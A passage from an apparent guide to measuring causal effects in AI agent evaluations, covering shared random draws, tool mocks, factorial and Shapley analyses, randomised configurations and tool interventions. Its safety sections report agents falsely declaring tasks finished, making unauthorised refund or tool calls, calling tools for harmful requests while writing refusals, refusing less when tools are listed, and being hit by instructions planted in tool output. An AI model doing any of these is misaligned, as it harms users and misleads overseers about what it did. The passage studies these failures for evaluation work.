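The covariance is positive if the two versions tend to succeed and fail together. Suppose the shop's agent resolves 60% of requests without the web and 66% with it, and all requests are equally hard. With separate draws, the variance of the difference is 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.464, and the shop needs about 1,980 pairs of runs to measure the effect to within 3 percentage points. If shared draws produce a correlation of 0.4 between the outcomes, the variance falls to 0.279 and about 1,190 pairs are enough.

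Corvelo Benz and colleagues found savings of this size with small Llama models on multiple-choice questions. With shared draws, comparing a 1-billion-parameter model with a 3-billion-parameter one took 40% fewer samples for the same error, and comparing very similar models took up to 75% fewer. Sharing draws made almost no difference when the models were very different. These models gave single short answers, whereas an agent's run gives the two versions many more chances to diverge.

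Sharing draws leaves each version's own success rate unchanged, so a poor match makes the measured difference less precise but doesn't bias it. Sharing can, however, change win rates, where a judge picks the better of two replies. In the example above, the version without the web would win 20.4% of comparisons with separate draws (0.60 × 0.34) but none with perfectly shared draws. Corvelo Benz and colleagues show that this can change the ranking of three or more models.

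Giving both runs the same seed isn't enough to make them share the same draws. If one version makes an extra web call, it uses extra random numbers, and its later draws no longer match the other version's. Mahale therefore computes each draw from a fixed key made up of the run, the step and the repetition. The shop could do the same for its simulated tools, so that the first refund attempt on an order times out in both versions or in neither. Mahale also shows that reusing the original draws and taking fresh ones define two different total effects of a step, which matters when tracing a single failure.

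Even with the right keys, the two versions will eventually choose different tokens because the intervention has changed the probabilities. How soon this happens depends on how the sampler turns random numbers into choices. Suppose an altered search result changes the probabilities of the agent's next action as follows. The last three columns give the chance that both versions take the action in that row.

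| Next action | Original | Altered | Shared uniform draw | Shared Gumbel noise | Maximal coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search again | 50% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Propose refund | 30% | 30% | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Reply to customer | 20% | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 60% | 75% | 80% |

With a shared uniform draw, both versions choose an action using the same random number between 0 and 1, and each action covers part of that range. "Propose refund" covers 0.5 to 0.8 in the original but 0.3 to 0.6 after the change. Its probability is still 30%, but the two intervals overlap only from 0.5 to 0.6.

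Maximal coupling avoids this loss. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (Daliri, Musco and Suresh, 2024) describes the procedure. If the original chose an action that had probability p and now has probability q, the altered version keeps that action with probability q/p, or always if q is at least p. Otherwise, it draws from the actions that have become more likely. In the table, when the original chose "search again", the altered version does the same 60% of the time and replies to the customer the other 40%. The two versions agree with probability 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Here TV is 0.2, so they agree 80% of the time, which is the most any method can achieve.

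Mahale compared maximal coupling with shared uniform draws on artificial token distributions, but did not test a language model. With 32 tokens and a total variation distance (TV) of 0.179, the two versions drew the same token 82.1% of the time with maximal coupling and 41.2% with shared uniform draws. With 100,000 tokens, closer to a real model's vocabulary, and almost the same TV, the rates were 82.0% and 0.4%. The rate for maximal coupling is always 1 − TV, but the rate for shared uniform draws depends heavily on how the probabilities differ. When they differed in another way over 32 tokens, with nearly the same TV, the rate for shared uniform draws was 59.5% instead of 41.2%.

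Maximal coupling needs both versions' full token probabilities at every step, so the evaluator has to store the original run's probabilities or recompute them. The Gumbel method is easier because neither version needs the other's probabilities. It gives each token its own random number uᵢ, shared by both versions, and each version picks the token with the smallest value of −ln(uᵢ)/pᵢ, where pᵢ is the token's probability in that version. Daliri and colleagues prove that the two versions pick the same token with probability at least (1 − TV)/(1 + TV), and on real language-model probabilities the method often came close to the maximum possible agreement. PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, already samples this way by default, according to Corvelo Benz and colleagues. The Gumbel method is probably the best choice for most evaluators.

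However, no method keeps long texts identical. If the intervention shifts the probabilities at each token by a total variation distance of only 0.01, two versions of a 200-token reply will be identical about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰), even with maximal coupling. After the first difference, the contexts differ, and the later probabilities usually move further apart. Once one version has called the web tool and the other has replied to the customer, their next draws are no longer for comparable decisions. This is why Shah considers common random numbers hard to use in agents and leaves them for later work. Sharing draws is likely to help most with interventions that change little and with outcomes soon after the fork.

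### Tools with real side effects

The shop cannot repeat a refund 500 times with real money. Mahale proposes labelling every tool as read-only, harmless to repeat, reversible, or unsafe to run again. A replay then has to block unsafe calls and record each one, because the intervention can change how often they occur. For example, if web retrieval makes the agent propose more refunds, and the evaluator drops every run that reaches a blocked call, the version with web retrieval loses more runs and the remaining runs are no longer comparable.

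To keep such runs, the evaluator needs a substitute for the tool. One option is a mock, a small program that imitates the tool's responses. Another is a sandbox, which runs the real software on an isolated copy of its data. The evaluator can also return the results recorded in the original run.

| Tool | Substitute | What the comparison loses |
|---|---|---|
| Policy search | The real search on a saved copy of the rules | Very little |
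| Account lookup | Sandbox with a copy of the order database | Changes that staff or other customers make during the run |
| Web retrieval | Pages saved during the original run | Any page the original run did not open |
| Refund tool | Mock that records the payment without making it | The bank's delays, refusals and partial failures |

Recorded results work only while the agent makes the same calls. If an intervention leads it to search for "kettle recall" instead of "kettle warranty", there is no recording to return, and returning the old page would be a second intervention. The evaluator can fetch the new page, but it may have changed since the original run, so Mahale asks for a record of each reading's time as well as its content.

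A sandbox can answer new calls and keeps the real software's errors and rules. It also has more state to save and restore, the source of the faults in the two benchmarks. Mocks take few resources and are easy to reset, and Shah uses them throughout, leaving real tools with side effects out of scope. But a mock reproduces only the behavior its developer expected. If the mock refund tool never times out, the evaluation will never reveal an agent that retries after a timeout and issues the refund twice. The shop can reduce this risk by basing the mock's delay and failure rates on the real tool's logs.

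## Switching components on and off: ablations, factorial experiments and randomised configurations

The usual experiment on an agent's components is the ablation. The evaluator removes one component from the full agent, reruns the same tasks and notes how the score changes. Testing five components this way takes only six versions of the agent, the full one and five with a single component removed. But ablations measure each component's effect only when all the others are present, and the others may duplicate part of that effect or interfere with it.

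### Two components that overlap

Suppose the shop tests its agent on a set of difficult requests, with and without retrieval (the policy search) and with and without a planner, which makes the model write out its steps before it acts. The agent resolves the following share of requests in each case.

| | No planner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Retrieval | 0.50 | 0.48 |

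Removing retrieval from the full agent lowers the score by only 0.03, so an ablation would suggest that retrieval hardly matters, but adding it to the bare agent raises the score by 0.10. Adding the planner to the bare agent raises the score by 0.05, but removing it from the full agent also raises the score, by 0.02. The contributions estimated by ablation, 0.03 for retrieval and −0.02 for the planner, add up to only 0.01, although the full agent scores 0.08 higher than the bare one.

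Statisticians call the difference between retrieval's two effects an interaction. It is 0.03 − 0.10 = −0.07, and the planner's two effects differ by the same amount. The interaction is negative because the two components together gain 0.08, which is less than the sum of their separate gains, 0.15.

Changing one thing at a time can also miss an effect. *CAM* (Lyu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied systems in which several agents write a program together, and introduced errors into the plans and designs the agents pass to one another. In 78.8% of cases, changing the planned programming language affected the correctness of the final program only in combination with another change. The later agents could presumably work around a single error.

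### Running every combination

A factorial experiment tests every combination of settings. With five components that are either on or off, there are 2⁵ = 32 versions of the agent. Every run provides information about every component, so if the shop can do 3,200 runs, it can compare 1,600 runs with a given component to 1,600 without it. An ablation study would divide the same runs among six versions, the full agent and five with one component removed, which leaves about 533 runs for each.

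Some of the 32 versions may combine settings that make no sense together. For example, the shop's approval rule has nothing to check when the refund tool is off. The rule's average effect over all 32 versions would include 16 in which it could not have done anything. The shop should leave such versions out and compare the rule's settings only where the refund tool is on.

The simplest summary of a factorial experiment is the main effect, a component's average effect over all combinations of the others. Retrieval's main effect is (0.10 + 0.03)/2 = 0.065. Another summary is the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide a group's winnings among its members. For component i among n components, it is

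φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other components, including the empty set. |S| is the number of components in the set, and v(S) is the score of an agent that has only those components. The formula gives the average change in score from adding component i, taken over every possible order of adding the components. Retrieval raises the score by 0.10 if it is added first and by 0.03 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0.065. The planner's is (0.05 − 0.02)/2 = 0.015. The two values add up to 0.08, which is the difference in score between the full agent and the bare one. Shapley values always add up to this difference.

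A component's Shapley value equals its main effect when the agent has two components, but the two can differ when it has five. With five, the main effect is the simple average of 16 comparisons between having and not having the component, one for each on/off combination of the other four. The Shapley value is a weighted average of the same comparisons. It gives a weight of 1/5 to adding the component to the bare agent, 1/5 to adding it when the other four are already on, and 1/20 or 1/30 to each of the remaining comparisons.

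Either average can lead the shop to the wrong decision. The planner has a positive Shapley value, but the best of the four agents doesn't have a planner. If the shop already uses retrieval, the relevant effect is −0.02. The values also depend on which components the evaluator includes, because each component changes the set of agents over which the others' effects are averaged.

Computer engineers face the same problem. *Inference of Component Effect on System Performance* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studied hyper-threading, which lets a processor core work on two threads (streams of instructions) at once. In one standard configuration, hyper-threading seemed to slow an Intel processor by 10%, but factorial and randomised experiments over many configurations gave an average gain of about 2%. But in one group of workloads, it slowed the processor by 6.5% to 13.5% when there were no more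 threads than cores, and sped it up by 8.6% to 21.6% when there were somewhat more. An engineer who knows how many threads a program uses would do better to use the estimate for that number than the average.

### Liu's 32 agents

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components, each a block of text in the prompt. The tool-use block described a search tool and how to submit an answer. The others told the model to plan, keep track of what it had found (memory), reason in fixed steps, or reflect after each result. The agents had at most four steps. The main tests used 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia page, and 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Liu scored HotpotQA answers from 0 to 1 by their word overlap with the correct answer, and GSM8K answers as right or wrong.

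The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion, and Claude Haiku 4.5. Not every model was tested with all 32 combinations, so there were 118 configurations in total. The table gives the Shapley values for the Llama models. The values in the last column were calculated by applying the formula to the 32 scores Liu lists for the 70B model.

| Component | 8B, HotpotQA | 8B, GSM8K | 70B, HotpotQA |
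|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 | +0.194 | +0.302 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 | +0.003 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 | −0.001 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 | −0.010 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 | −0.023 |

Tool use has the largest value, but part of that value is an artefact. Agents without the tool-use block had no instructions for submitting an answer, so they would have scored badly even on questions they could answer from memory. Planning has a negative value throughout. On HotpotQA, adding planning lowered the 8B model's score in 15 of Liu's 16 combinations without it. This result may not hold for longer tasks, because a four-step limit gives a plan little chance to help.

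All these values come from a single random seed, but Liu repeated some of the 8B HotpotQA tests with ten seeds. In those tests, tool use alone averaged 0.233, compared with 0.177 for the full agent (p = 0.023). All ten larger combinations that Liu lists averaged lower than tool use alone, six of them with p below 0.05. These repeated tests are the study's best evidence that extra components can do harm. On GSM8K, the best agent combined tool use, reasoning and reflection. It got 43% right, compared with 24% for the full agent and 22% for tool use alone, but Liu ran it with only one seed.

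Liu also reports that in every setting, at least one smaller agent matched or beat the full one. This is weak evidence by itself, because if all 16 agents with tool use were equally good, the full one would come first only one time in 16 by chance. An evaluator can avoid this selection bias by choosing the best combination on one set of tasks and measuring its advantage on another.

A control for prompt length is also probably confounded by tool access. Agents with two real components scored 0.198, and agents with meaningless text of the same length scored 0.031, which is about what agents without tools scored. A better placebo would have kept the tool-use block and replaced only the other components.

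### Why an additive model can fit well and still mislead

An additive model assigns each component a fixed number and predicts an agent's score by adding the numbers for its components. Liu found that an additive model explained 91.6% of the variation among the 32 scores for the 8B model on HotpotQA. It also predicted held-out scores better than a model with an extra term for every pair of components. Liu concludes that developers can assess components independently, but the same study reports that a component's effect can change sign depending on which others are present. Adding structured reasoning to tool use lowered the score by 0.067, while adding it to tool use, planning and reflection raised the score by 0.094.

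Both results are possible because tool use has such a large effect. Agents with it averaged 0.204 and agents without it 0.043, and this difference accounts for 86% of the variation among Liu's 32 scores. Adding a fixed number for each of the other four components explains only about two fifths of the remaining variation. The additive model therefore does poorly on the only variation that matters to a developer who has already decided to use tools.

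Some of the apparent sign changes are probably noise. The agent with tool use, planning, reasoning and reflection scored 0.254 with the first seed but averaged 0.170 over ten, so the gain of 0.094 may be largely due to chance.

| Change in score when added to tool use | First seed | Average of ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Structured reasoning | −0.067 | −0.018 |
| Reflection | −0.072 | −0.040 |
| Both | −0.013 | −0.013 |
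| Interaction | +0.126 | +0.045 |

The interaction shrinks by almost two thirds. Liu made 325 comparisons of a component's effect in a smaller and a larger combination. The effect was greater in the larger combination in 56% of them, but Liu does not claim that this differs from chance. None of the 20 largest differences was significant after correction for the number of tests.

In Liu's GSM8K results, adding reflection to tool use raised accuracy from 22% to 33%, and then adding reasoning raised it to 43%, the best score of all. These results contradict Liu's further argument that developers can't find the best agent by adding one component at a time, because every single addition to tool use would lower the GSM8K score.

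### Whether an effect carries over to a larger model

Adding reflection to tool use lowered the 8B model's HotpotQA score by 0.072 and raised the 70B model's by the same amount. Reflection's Shapley value, which averages its effect across combinations of components, does not show this reversal. It was +0.004 for the 8B model and −0.001 for the 70B model, because reflection lowered the 70B model's score in other combinations.

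The reversal may not be real, though. Liu ran the 70B model with only one seed and with its weights compressed to 4 bits. In the ten-seed tests of the 8B model, the gap between tool use alone and the full agent had a standard deviation of about 0.065 across seeds. If the 70B model's scores vary as much, a change of 0.072 in one seed could easily be chance. The 70B model's best agent beat its full agent by 19%, which could also be chance (p = 0.13).

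Liu tested eight combinations with Claude Haiku 4.5 and found almost no differences. Tool use alone scored 0.396 and the full agent 0.398. A stronger model may plan and reflect without being told to, in which case the extra text neither helps nor harms. We can't tell from Liu's prompts whether the same is true of components that give a model something it lacks, such as a database of past conversations. The models are also old by now. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists Haiku 5.5 from October. When the shop changes its model, it should repeat at least the comparisons its design depends on.

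### Swapping models inside the agent, and agents around the model

An earlier Shapley study, *Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), replaced components instead of removing them. It divided an agent into planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules, each run by a language model. All four modules started with a small model, Llama 3 8B, which was then replaced with a stronger model in every combination of modules, giving 16 configurations including the original. The tasks included shopping, booking tickets, mathematics and controlling a robot.

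In this design, every version of the agent is complete and can submit an answer, which avoids the problem with Liu's tool-use block. But a high value for planning shows only that a better model improves the plans, not whether the agent needs a planning module. The values also depend on the small model. If that model already reflects well, reflection will get a low value however important it is. Liu's negative values for planning therefore don't conflict with a positive one from Yang and colleagues.

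Several 2026 studies cross whole models with whole harnesses (another word for scaffolds), and they reach different conclusions about how much the harness matters. *How good is your harness?* statistically separates the effects of model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and finds that choosing the best harness gains about as much as choosing the best model. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks. The same model's success rate differed by at most 8 points between harnesses, but the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Arena (2026), a company that ranks AI models by their performance for its users, tested 21 combinations of model and harness and also found that the harness could change costs considerably even where success rates were similar.

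Part of the disagreement may come from which harnesses were compared, since including one bad harness makes the choice of harness look more important. With 50 tasks, 8 points is only four tasks. The effect of a component within the harness can also depend on the situation. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) kept the model and tasks fixed and changed how the harness handled long contexts, mainly by shortening old tool results. The effect was large when the context was filling up.

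*Evaluating System Design Choices in Biomedical AI Agents* comes closer to what the shop would do. It tests six combinations of a tool retriever and a critic (a component that reviews the agent's work) with two models on 50 tasks. The best version, GPT-4.1 with the retriever and a critic at the end of the run, got 60% right. With only 50 tasks, the 95% interval around that score is about ±14 points, so the study can suggest which combinations to test further but can't rank them reliably.

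### Drawing the configuration at random

Testing every combination becomes impractical when components have many options. Ten models, four retrievers and three approval rules make 120 versions. The evaluator can instead pick an option for each component at random in every session. Few sessions will have the same configuration, but many will share any given option, and the other components will vary in the same way whichever option is used.

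This is the idea behind Agent Arena, which Arena launched in June 2026. Users bring their own work, such as programming or research, and Arena measures how it goes. For component k and option t, Arena defines the effect on outcome Y as

τ(k → t) = E[Y(Tₖ = t) − Y]

T is the configuration, and the average is over configurations drawn from a baseline distribution, usually one in which all options are equally likely. The effect therefore compares an option with the average of all options, including itself. To estimate it, Arena gives each session i a weight,

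wᵢ = product over components of q/p

where p is the probability with which Arena drew the option in that session and q is its probability in the baseline. The estimate is the weighted average outcome of sessions with option t, minus the weighted average of all sessions. The estimator is "self-normalised" because each average divides by the sum of its weights instead of the number of sessions.

Suppose the shop sends 800 sessions to a small model, which resolves 70%, and 200 to a large one, which resolves 80%. An equal baseline gives each small-model session a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each large-model session a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so each model's sessions have a total weight of 500. The weighted average is 75%, so the small model's effect is −5 points and the large model's is +5. Without weights, the average would be 72% and the effects −2 and +8, because the shop used the small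 model more often. Switching from the small model to the large one gains 10 points with or without weights.

When many components have uneven probabilities, a few rare sessions can have weights large enough to dominate the estimate. With five components, each drawn 80/20, a session's weight can range from 0.1 to 98. Equal probabilities avoid this problem.

In one week around the launch, Agent Arena handled 160,480 tasks in 128,244 sessions, or about 7,000 sessions for each of the 18 models if Arena divided them evenly. But Arena varied only the main model, which decides which tools to call. The formula covers any number of components, but according to the help page that Arena updated on 18 November, its index still ranks only main models, not tools, prompts or harnesses.

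Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026) reports that Arena also changed the baseline that day, anchoring scores to a set of established models. This keeps a model's score from falling just because a better model joins and raises the average. If the shop measured effects against the average and added a third model that resolved 90% of sessions, the average would rise from 75% to 80%, and the large model's effect would drop from +5 to 0. By that day the index covered more than 10.9 million sessions.

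Random assignment makes the sessions comparable, but scoring only some of them can bias the comparison. At first, Arena scored recovery from command-line errors only in sessions where an error had occurred. Suppose one model makes errors in 10 of 100 sessions and fixes 5, while another makes errors in 40 of 100 and fixes 30. The second model has the better recovery rate, 75% against 50%, but leaves twice as many sessions with an unfixed error. According to its changelog, Arena corrected this in October by measuring failures per command, after making a similar change in September to its score for how well models respond to corrections.

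Arena also switches to another model during a session if a response is likely to fail. To preserve the randomised comparison, an evaluator has to count such a session under the model first assigned to it. Dropping the session or crediting it to the replacement would favour models that fail often.

### Effects on safety

Few factorial experiments measure safety. Liu, Yang and colleagues, and the harness comparisons measured success or cost. Yu's financial scenarios crossed two models with access to tools, but varied no other component. Arena's Alignment Index, published in October 2026, compares 27 models over 90,000 sessions and counts unauthorised actions, false claims about what the user said, and false claims that a task is complete. It is a much larger test of safety in ordinary use than the others, but the model is the only component it compares.

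The shop would have good reason to test its components together. Suppose it tests all four combinations of web retrieval and the approval rule, each on or off, and finds these rates of forbidden payments.

| | Web off | Web on | Effect of the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rule off | 12% | 26% | +14 points |
| Approval rule on | 2.9% | 8.2% | +5.3 points |

The web causes more forbidden payments when the rule is off, so a test with the rule on would understate the danger if the rule later failed. The rule prevents more forbidden payments with the web on (17.8 per hundred requests, compared with 9.1 with it off) but a smaller percentage of them (68%, compared with 76%). Whether it works better with the web on therefore depends on which measure is used. The number prevented helps the shop decide whether the rule's benefit justifies its drawbacks, while the lower percentage shows that a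 larger share of the payments added by the web get past the rule. The shop should report the rate of forbidden payments for all four combinations of web and rule.

### How many runs an experiment needs

Researchers usually plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, comparing success rates p₁ and p₀ on separate sets of requests takes about

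n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

runs of each version. If both versions handle the same requests, only requests with different outcomes help to tell them apart. With d as the share of such requests, the evaluator needs about 7.85 × d / (p₁ − p₀)² requests, each run once with each version.

| What the shop wants to detect | What it needs |
|---|---|
| 60% against 65% resolved, separate requests | 1,470 runs of each version |
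| 60% against 65% resolved, same requests, 15% of pairs differ | 470 requests, run with both versions |
| 1% against 2% forbidden payments, separate requests | 2,300 runs of each version |
| The interaction of −0.07 between retrieval and planner, separate requests | 1,580 runs of each of the four versions |

Testing both configurations on the same requests cuts the total from 2,940 runs to 940. Detecting an interaction takes four times as many runs as detecting a main effect of the same size, because the estimate combines the errors of four averages. If an evaluator tests both configurations on the same 100 questions, as in most of Liu's comparisons, and their results differ on 15% of them, the evaluator could reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more.

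These figures assume that every request is different. Ten runs on each of 147 requests give less information than one run on each of 1,470 requests, because a request that is hard in one run will probably be hard in the other nine.

Measuring rare failures takes the most runs. If a version makes no forbidden payment in 300 runs, its true rate may still be as high as 1%. The shop can reduce the number of runs by testing on requests chosen to provoke forbidden payments, such as those from customers who insist on refunds for worn shoes. If the two versions' rates on these requests are 10% and 20%, about 200 runs of each are enough to detect the difference. The measured effect then applies to those requests, so the shop must know how common they are to estimate how many forbidden payments the change would prevent in ordinary use.

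## Intervening on tools: access, the decision to call, and what comes back

In the earlier example, giving the shop's agent web retrieval raised the share of resolved requests from 60% to 66%. The gain could come from the tool's description in the prompt, the model's choice of when to search, or the pages the search returns. An evaluator can test these separately by adding the tool to the model's list or removing it (access), by forcing or forbidding a call while the tool stays on the list, and by replacing what a call returns. Suppose the shop runs the same requests under five conditions.

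| Condition | Requests resolved | Unauthorised refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Web tool not on the list | 60% | 2.9% |
| On the list, calls forbidden | 58% | 2.9% |
| On the list, exactly one call forced | 63% | 10.4% |
| On the list, model decides | 66% | 8.2% |
| On the list, model decides, every call returns "no relevant pages found" | 57% | 3.0% |

Access to the search tool adds 6 points. Listing the tool without letting the model use it lowers the score by 2 points, so the calls the model chooses to make add 8. Forcing a call in every run adds only 5, which means the model is fairly good at deciding when to search. The pages the search returns add 9 points and cause nearly all the extra unauthorised refunds. The shop might therefore do better to filter the pages than to remove the tool.

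None of these effects can be measured by comparing runs where the agent chose to call the tool with runs where it didn't. In *CodeCompass* (2026), coding agents scored 99.5% on average when they used a tool for exploring a program's structure and 80.2% when they ignored it. But the agents never used the tool in the 30 runs on one group of tasks, so the 19-point gap is between averages over different mixes of tasks.

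### Access changes behaviour even without a call

To measure the effect of access, the evaluator runs the same requests with and without the tool on the model's tool list, updates any instructions that mention it, and leaves the model free to call it or not. This gives the total effect of installing the tool.

Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, asked six models 500 simple questions, each with and without a tool that was related to the topic but useless for answering the question. Adding the tool lowered the models' accuracy from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of cases. For example, it correctly named the instrument that measures wind speed when it had no tool, but when given a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-OSS 20B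 lost almost no accuracy.

Dividing the effect of access by the call rate therefore doesn't give the effect of a tool call. Researchers often use this kind of division in medical trials when some patients don't take the treatment offered. They divide the effect of the offer by the share of patients it led to take the treatment. For a tool, the same method would assume that access affects the outcome only through calls. For Flash-Lite, dividing a loss of 76 points by a call rate of 7.8% gives a loss of 974 points per call, which is impossible.

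The effect of access also depends on how the prompt describes the tool. According to *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), Phi-4 called the same tool in 45%, 92% or 77% of tasks about graphs, depending on which of three descriptions the prompt used. Qwen2.5 72B's call rate on those tasks varied by 99 percentage points across wordings of the prompt, but didn't vary once every wording ended in the same sentence. The shop should test the exact text it plans to use, or several versions if it hasn't decided.

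The effect of tool access measured with one model may not hold for another. In *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), adding the same tools to an agent that operates a computer raised its success rate with a reasoning model and lowered it with a non-reasoning model. The non-reasoning model used the tools in only 10.4% of tasks, and it more often declared a task finished when it wasn't.

### Refusal when a tool is present

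Access can also affect safety, but the right control is hard to find. In Yu's financial scenarios, a model without a transfer tool could not make a forbidden transfer, so Yu could score only what the chatbots wrote. Yu's summary reports perfect compliance for both chatbots, but in the detailed results Mistral 7B gave advice that broke the rules in 18% of cases in two of the five scenario types. The experiment measures how often the models break the rules when they are able to, but not whether having the tool made them less willing to refuse.

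*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, by a team at KU Leuven, added the missing condition, in which the model can see the tools but is told to answer in prose. The study tested eight open models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, on harmful requests from the AgentHarm benchmark. The table shows how often three of the models refused.

| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 32B | Gemma 4 12B |
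|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 94.1% | 96.8% | 93.5% |
| Prompt describes an agent, no tools | 96.3% | 96.9% | 94.0% |
| Tools listed, model told to answer in prose | 55.1% | 81.1% | 87.1% |
| Tools listed, model told to act | 9.6% | 29.5% | 78.0% |

Describing the model as an agent made little difference. Listing the tools accounted for 23% to 62% of the total fall in refusals, depending on the model. However, the scoring also changes at this step, from a judge model that reads the reply to a program that looks for harmful tool calls, and this may explain some of the fall.

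The team then examined the models' internal activations to see whether refusal works the same way in chat and with tools. A simple score computed from these activations separated harmful from harmless requests. When fitted on chat requests and applied to requests with tools, the score still ranked the harmful request above the harmless one in 76% to 91% of pairs, so the activations still contained information about harm. But at the same harm score, the models refused less often with tools. Among the third of harmful requests with the lowest scores, this gap was 43 to 98 percentage points.

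The models also relied on partly different neurons in the two settings. In seven of the eight models, switching off the neurons that mattered most in one setting weakened the harm signal there more than switching off those that mattered most in the other. Refusal through tools therefore seems to be a somewhat different process, in which the model needs a stronger signal of harm before it refuses. The experiments were run with reasoning modes off where possible, so the result may not carry over to agents that reason at length before acting. The experiments also don't show which stage of training causes the difference.

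### Forcing and forbidding calls

To measure the effect of a call, the evaluator keeps the tool on the list in every run and controls whether the agent calls it. Many model providers offer a setting that requires or rules out a tool call at the next step. The evaluator can also fork the run at that point, forcing a call in one copy and preventing it in the other. Ruling out a call in advance differs from blocking one the model has already proposed, because a block usually adds an error message to the context.

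Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, tested seven models with web search absent, forced, and left to the model. On 500 requests to describe people, places and other entities, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search, 0.86 with a forced search, and 0.85 when it decided for itself and searched 32% of the time. Search barely changed the average score, but it helped with some requests and hurt on others. Taking the better of the forced and no-search answers for each request would have given a score of 0.94. That figure is too optimistic because GPT-5.5's answers vary from run to run, so picking the better of two partly selects for luck. Wu and colleagues also removed the tool in the no-search condition, so their comparison combines the effect of calling the tool with the effect of having access to it.

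*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that telling a model to search less suppressed necessary calls along with unnecessary ones. A rule that used the model's internal activations to predict whether it needed the tool cut calls by 38%, while accuracy fell by only 1.7%.

### What makes a model call a tool for a harmful request

An evaluator can also change the request and measure how that affects the decision to call a tool. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) did this with seven open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters and 296 harmful behaviours from an established benchmark. Each request included the address of a real web page on the topic, which the model could fetch with a tool. The models fetched the page for 8% to 90% of the harmful requests, and for 95% to 100% of requests that only asked for a summary of the same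 page.

On average, 74.5% of the responses that followed a call for a harmful request were harmful. But withholding the call doesn't make a response safe. Mistral 7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of harmful requests, and often answered the others from memory. The total rate of harmful responses is

P(harm) = P(call) × P(harm | call) + P(no call) × P(harm | no call)

which for Mistral 7B is 7.8% + 59.5%, or about 67%. An evaluator who scored only the runs with a call would have reported 7.8%. These rates don't show what a call causes, because the models chose when to make one. That would take a comparison of forced and forbidden calls on the same requests.

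For 147 of the behaviours, Nawal and colleagues could split the request into a topic, an operation (what the user wants done) and a phrase asking for detail. GPT-4o then wrote versions of each request with every combination of original and neutral parts, keeping the web address the same. The table gives the average share of requests for which the seven models fetched the page.

| | Neutral topic, no detail | Harmful topic, no detail | Neutral topic, detail | Harmful topic, detail |
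|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral operation | 86.3% | 84.8% | 83.3% | 81.6% |
| Harmful operation | 74.0% | 66.3% | 70.6% | 48.8% |
| Difference | −12.3 | −18.5 | −12.7 | −32.8 |

Averaged over the four columns, the harmful operation lowers the call rate by 19 points, compared with 8 for the topic and 7 for the request for detail. The operation matters almost three times as much when the other two parts are also present, as in the original requests, where it lowers the call rate by 33 points. The effect also differs between models, from a drop of 40 points for Llama 3.2 3B to a rise of 6 for Mistral 7B. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed drops of 23 to 51 points.

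Nawal and colleagues don't claim that harmful intent alone explains the 19 points. Replacing the operation changes the request's meaning, its wording, how practical the answer would be and sometimes how natural the sentence sounds, and the experiment can't separate their effects. They suggest that people write pairs of requests that differ in only one respect. A second model checked GPT-4o's division of the requests and accepted all three parts in only 86 of 134 cases, but the effect in those 86 was still 19 points.

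Combining a safety warning with a more restrictive tool description lowered the rate of harmful calls from 57.4% to 43.2% on average across six models, but slightly raised the rate for Qwen2.5 7B.

Evaluators need to score the calls themselves, because what a model writes can contradict what it does. In Nawal and colleagues' tests, a written refusal accompanied 33.6% of the calls made for harmful requests. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found the same contradiction in six larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The wording of the system prompt changed the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 percentage points for the most stable model and 57 for the least. Blocking forbidden calls reduced leaks of personal data but had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted such calls, so an evaluator who counts only completed calls, such as a shop counting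 completed payments, would miss the blocked attempts.

The score must also depend on what a call would do. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes tests in which an attacker plants instructions in the text a tool returns. In the same recorded runs, the attack succeeded 21.7% of the time if any use of the targeted tool counted, but 1.2% if the call's details had to match the attacker's aim. For the shop, a call to the refund tool counts as a forbidden payment only if the amount, order or recipient is wrong.

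### Changing what a tool returns

An evaluator can measure the effect of a tool's result by letting the model make its own call, replacing the response before the model sees it, and letting the run continue. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) swapped one identifier in a tool's response for another valid one and replayed 120 customer-service runs from that point. The change carried through to the expected later calls in only 32 runs. In the rest, the agent didn't rely on that field or found another way to proceed. The number of successful runs didn't fall (it was 15 before the change and 22 after), so an evaluator who changes a result should record the calls that follow as well as the final score.

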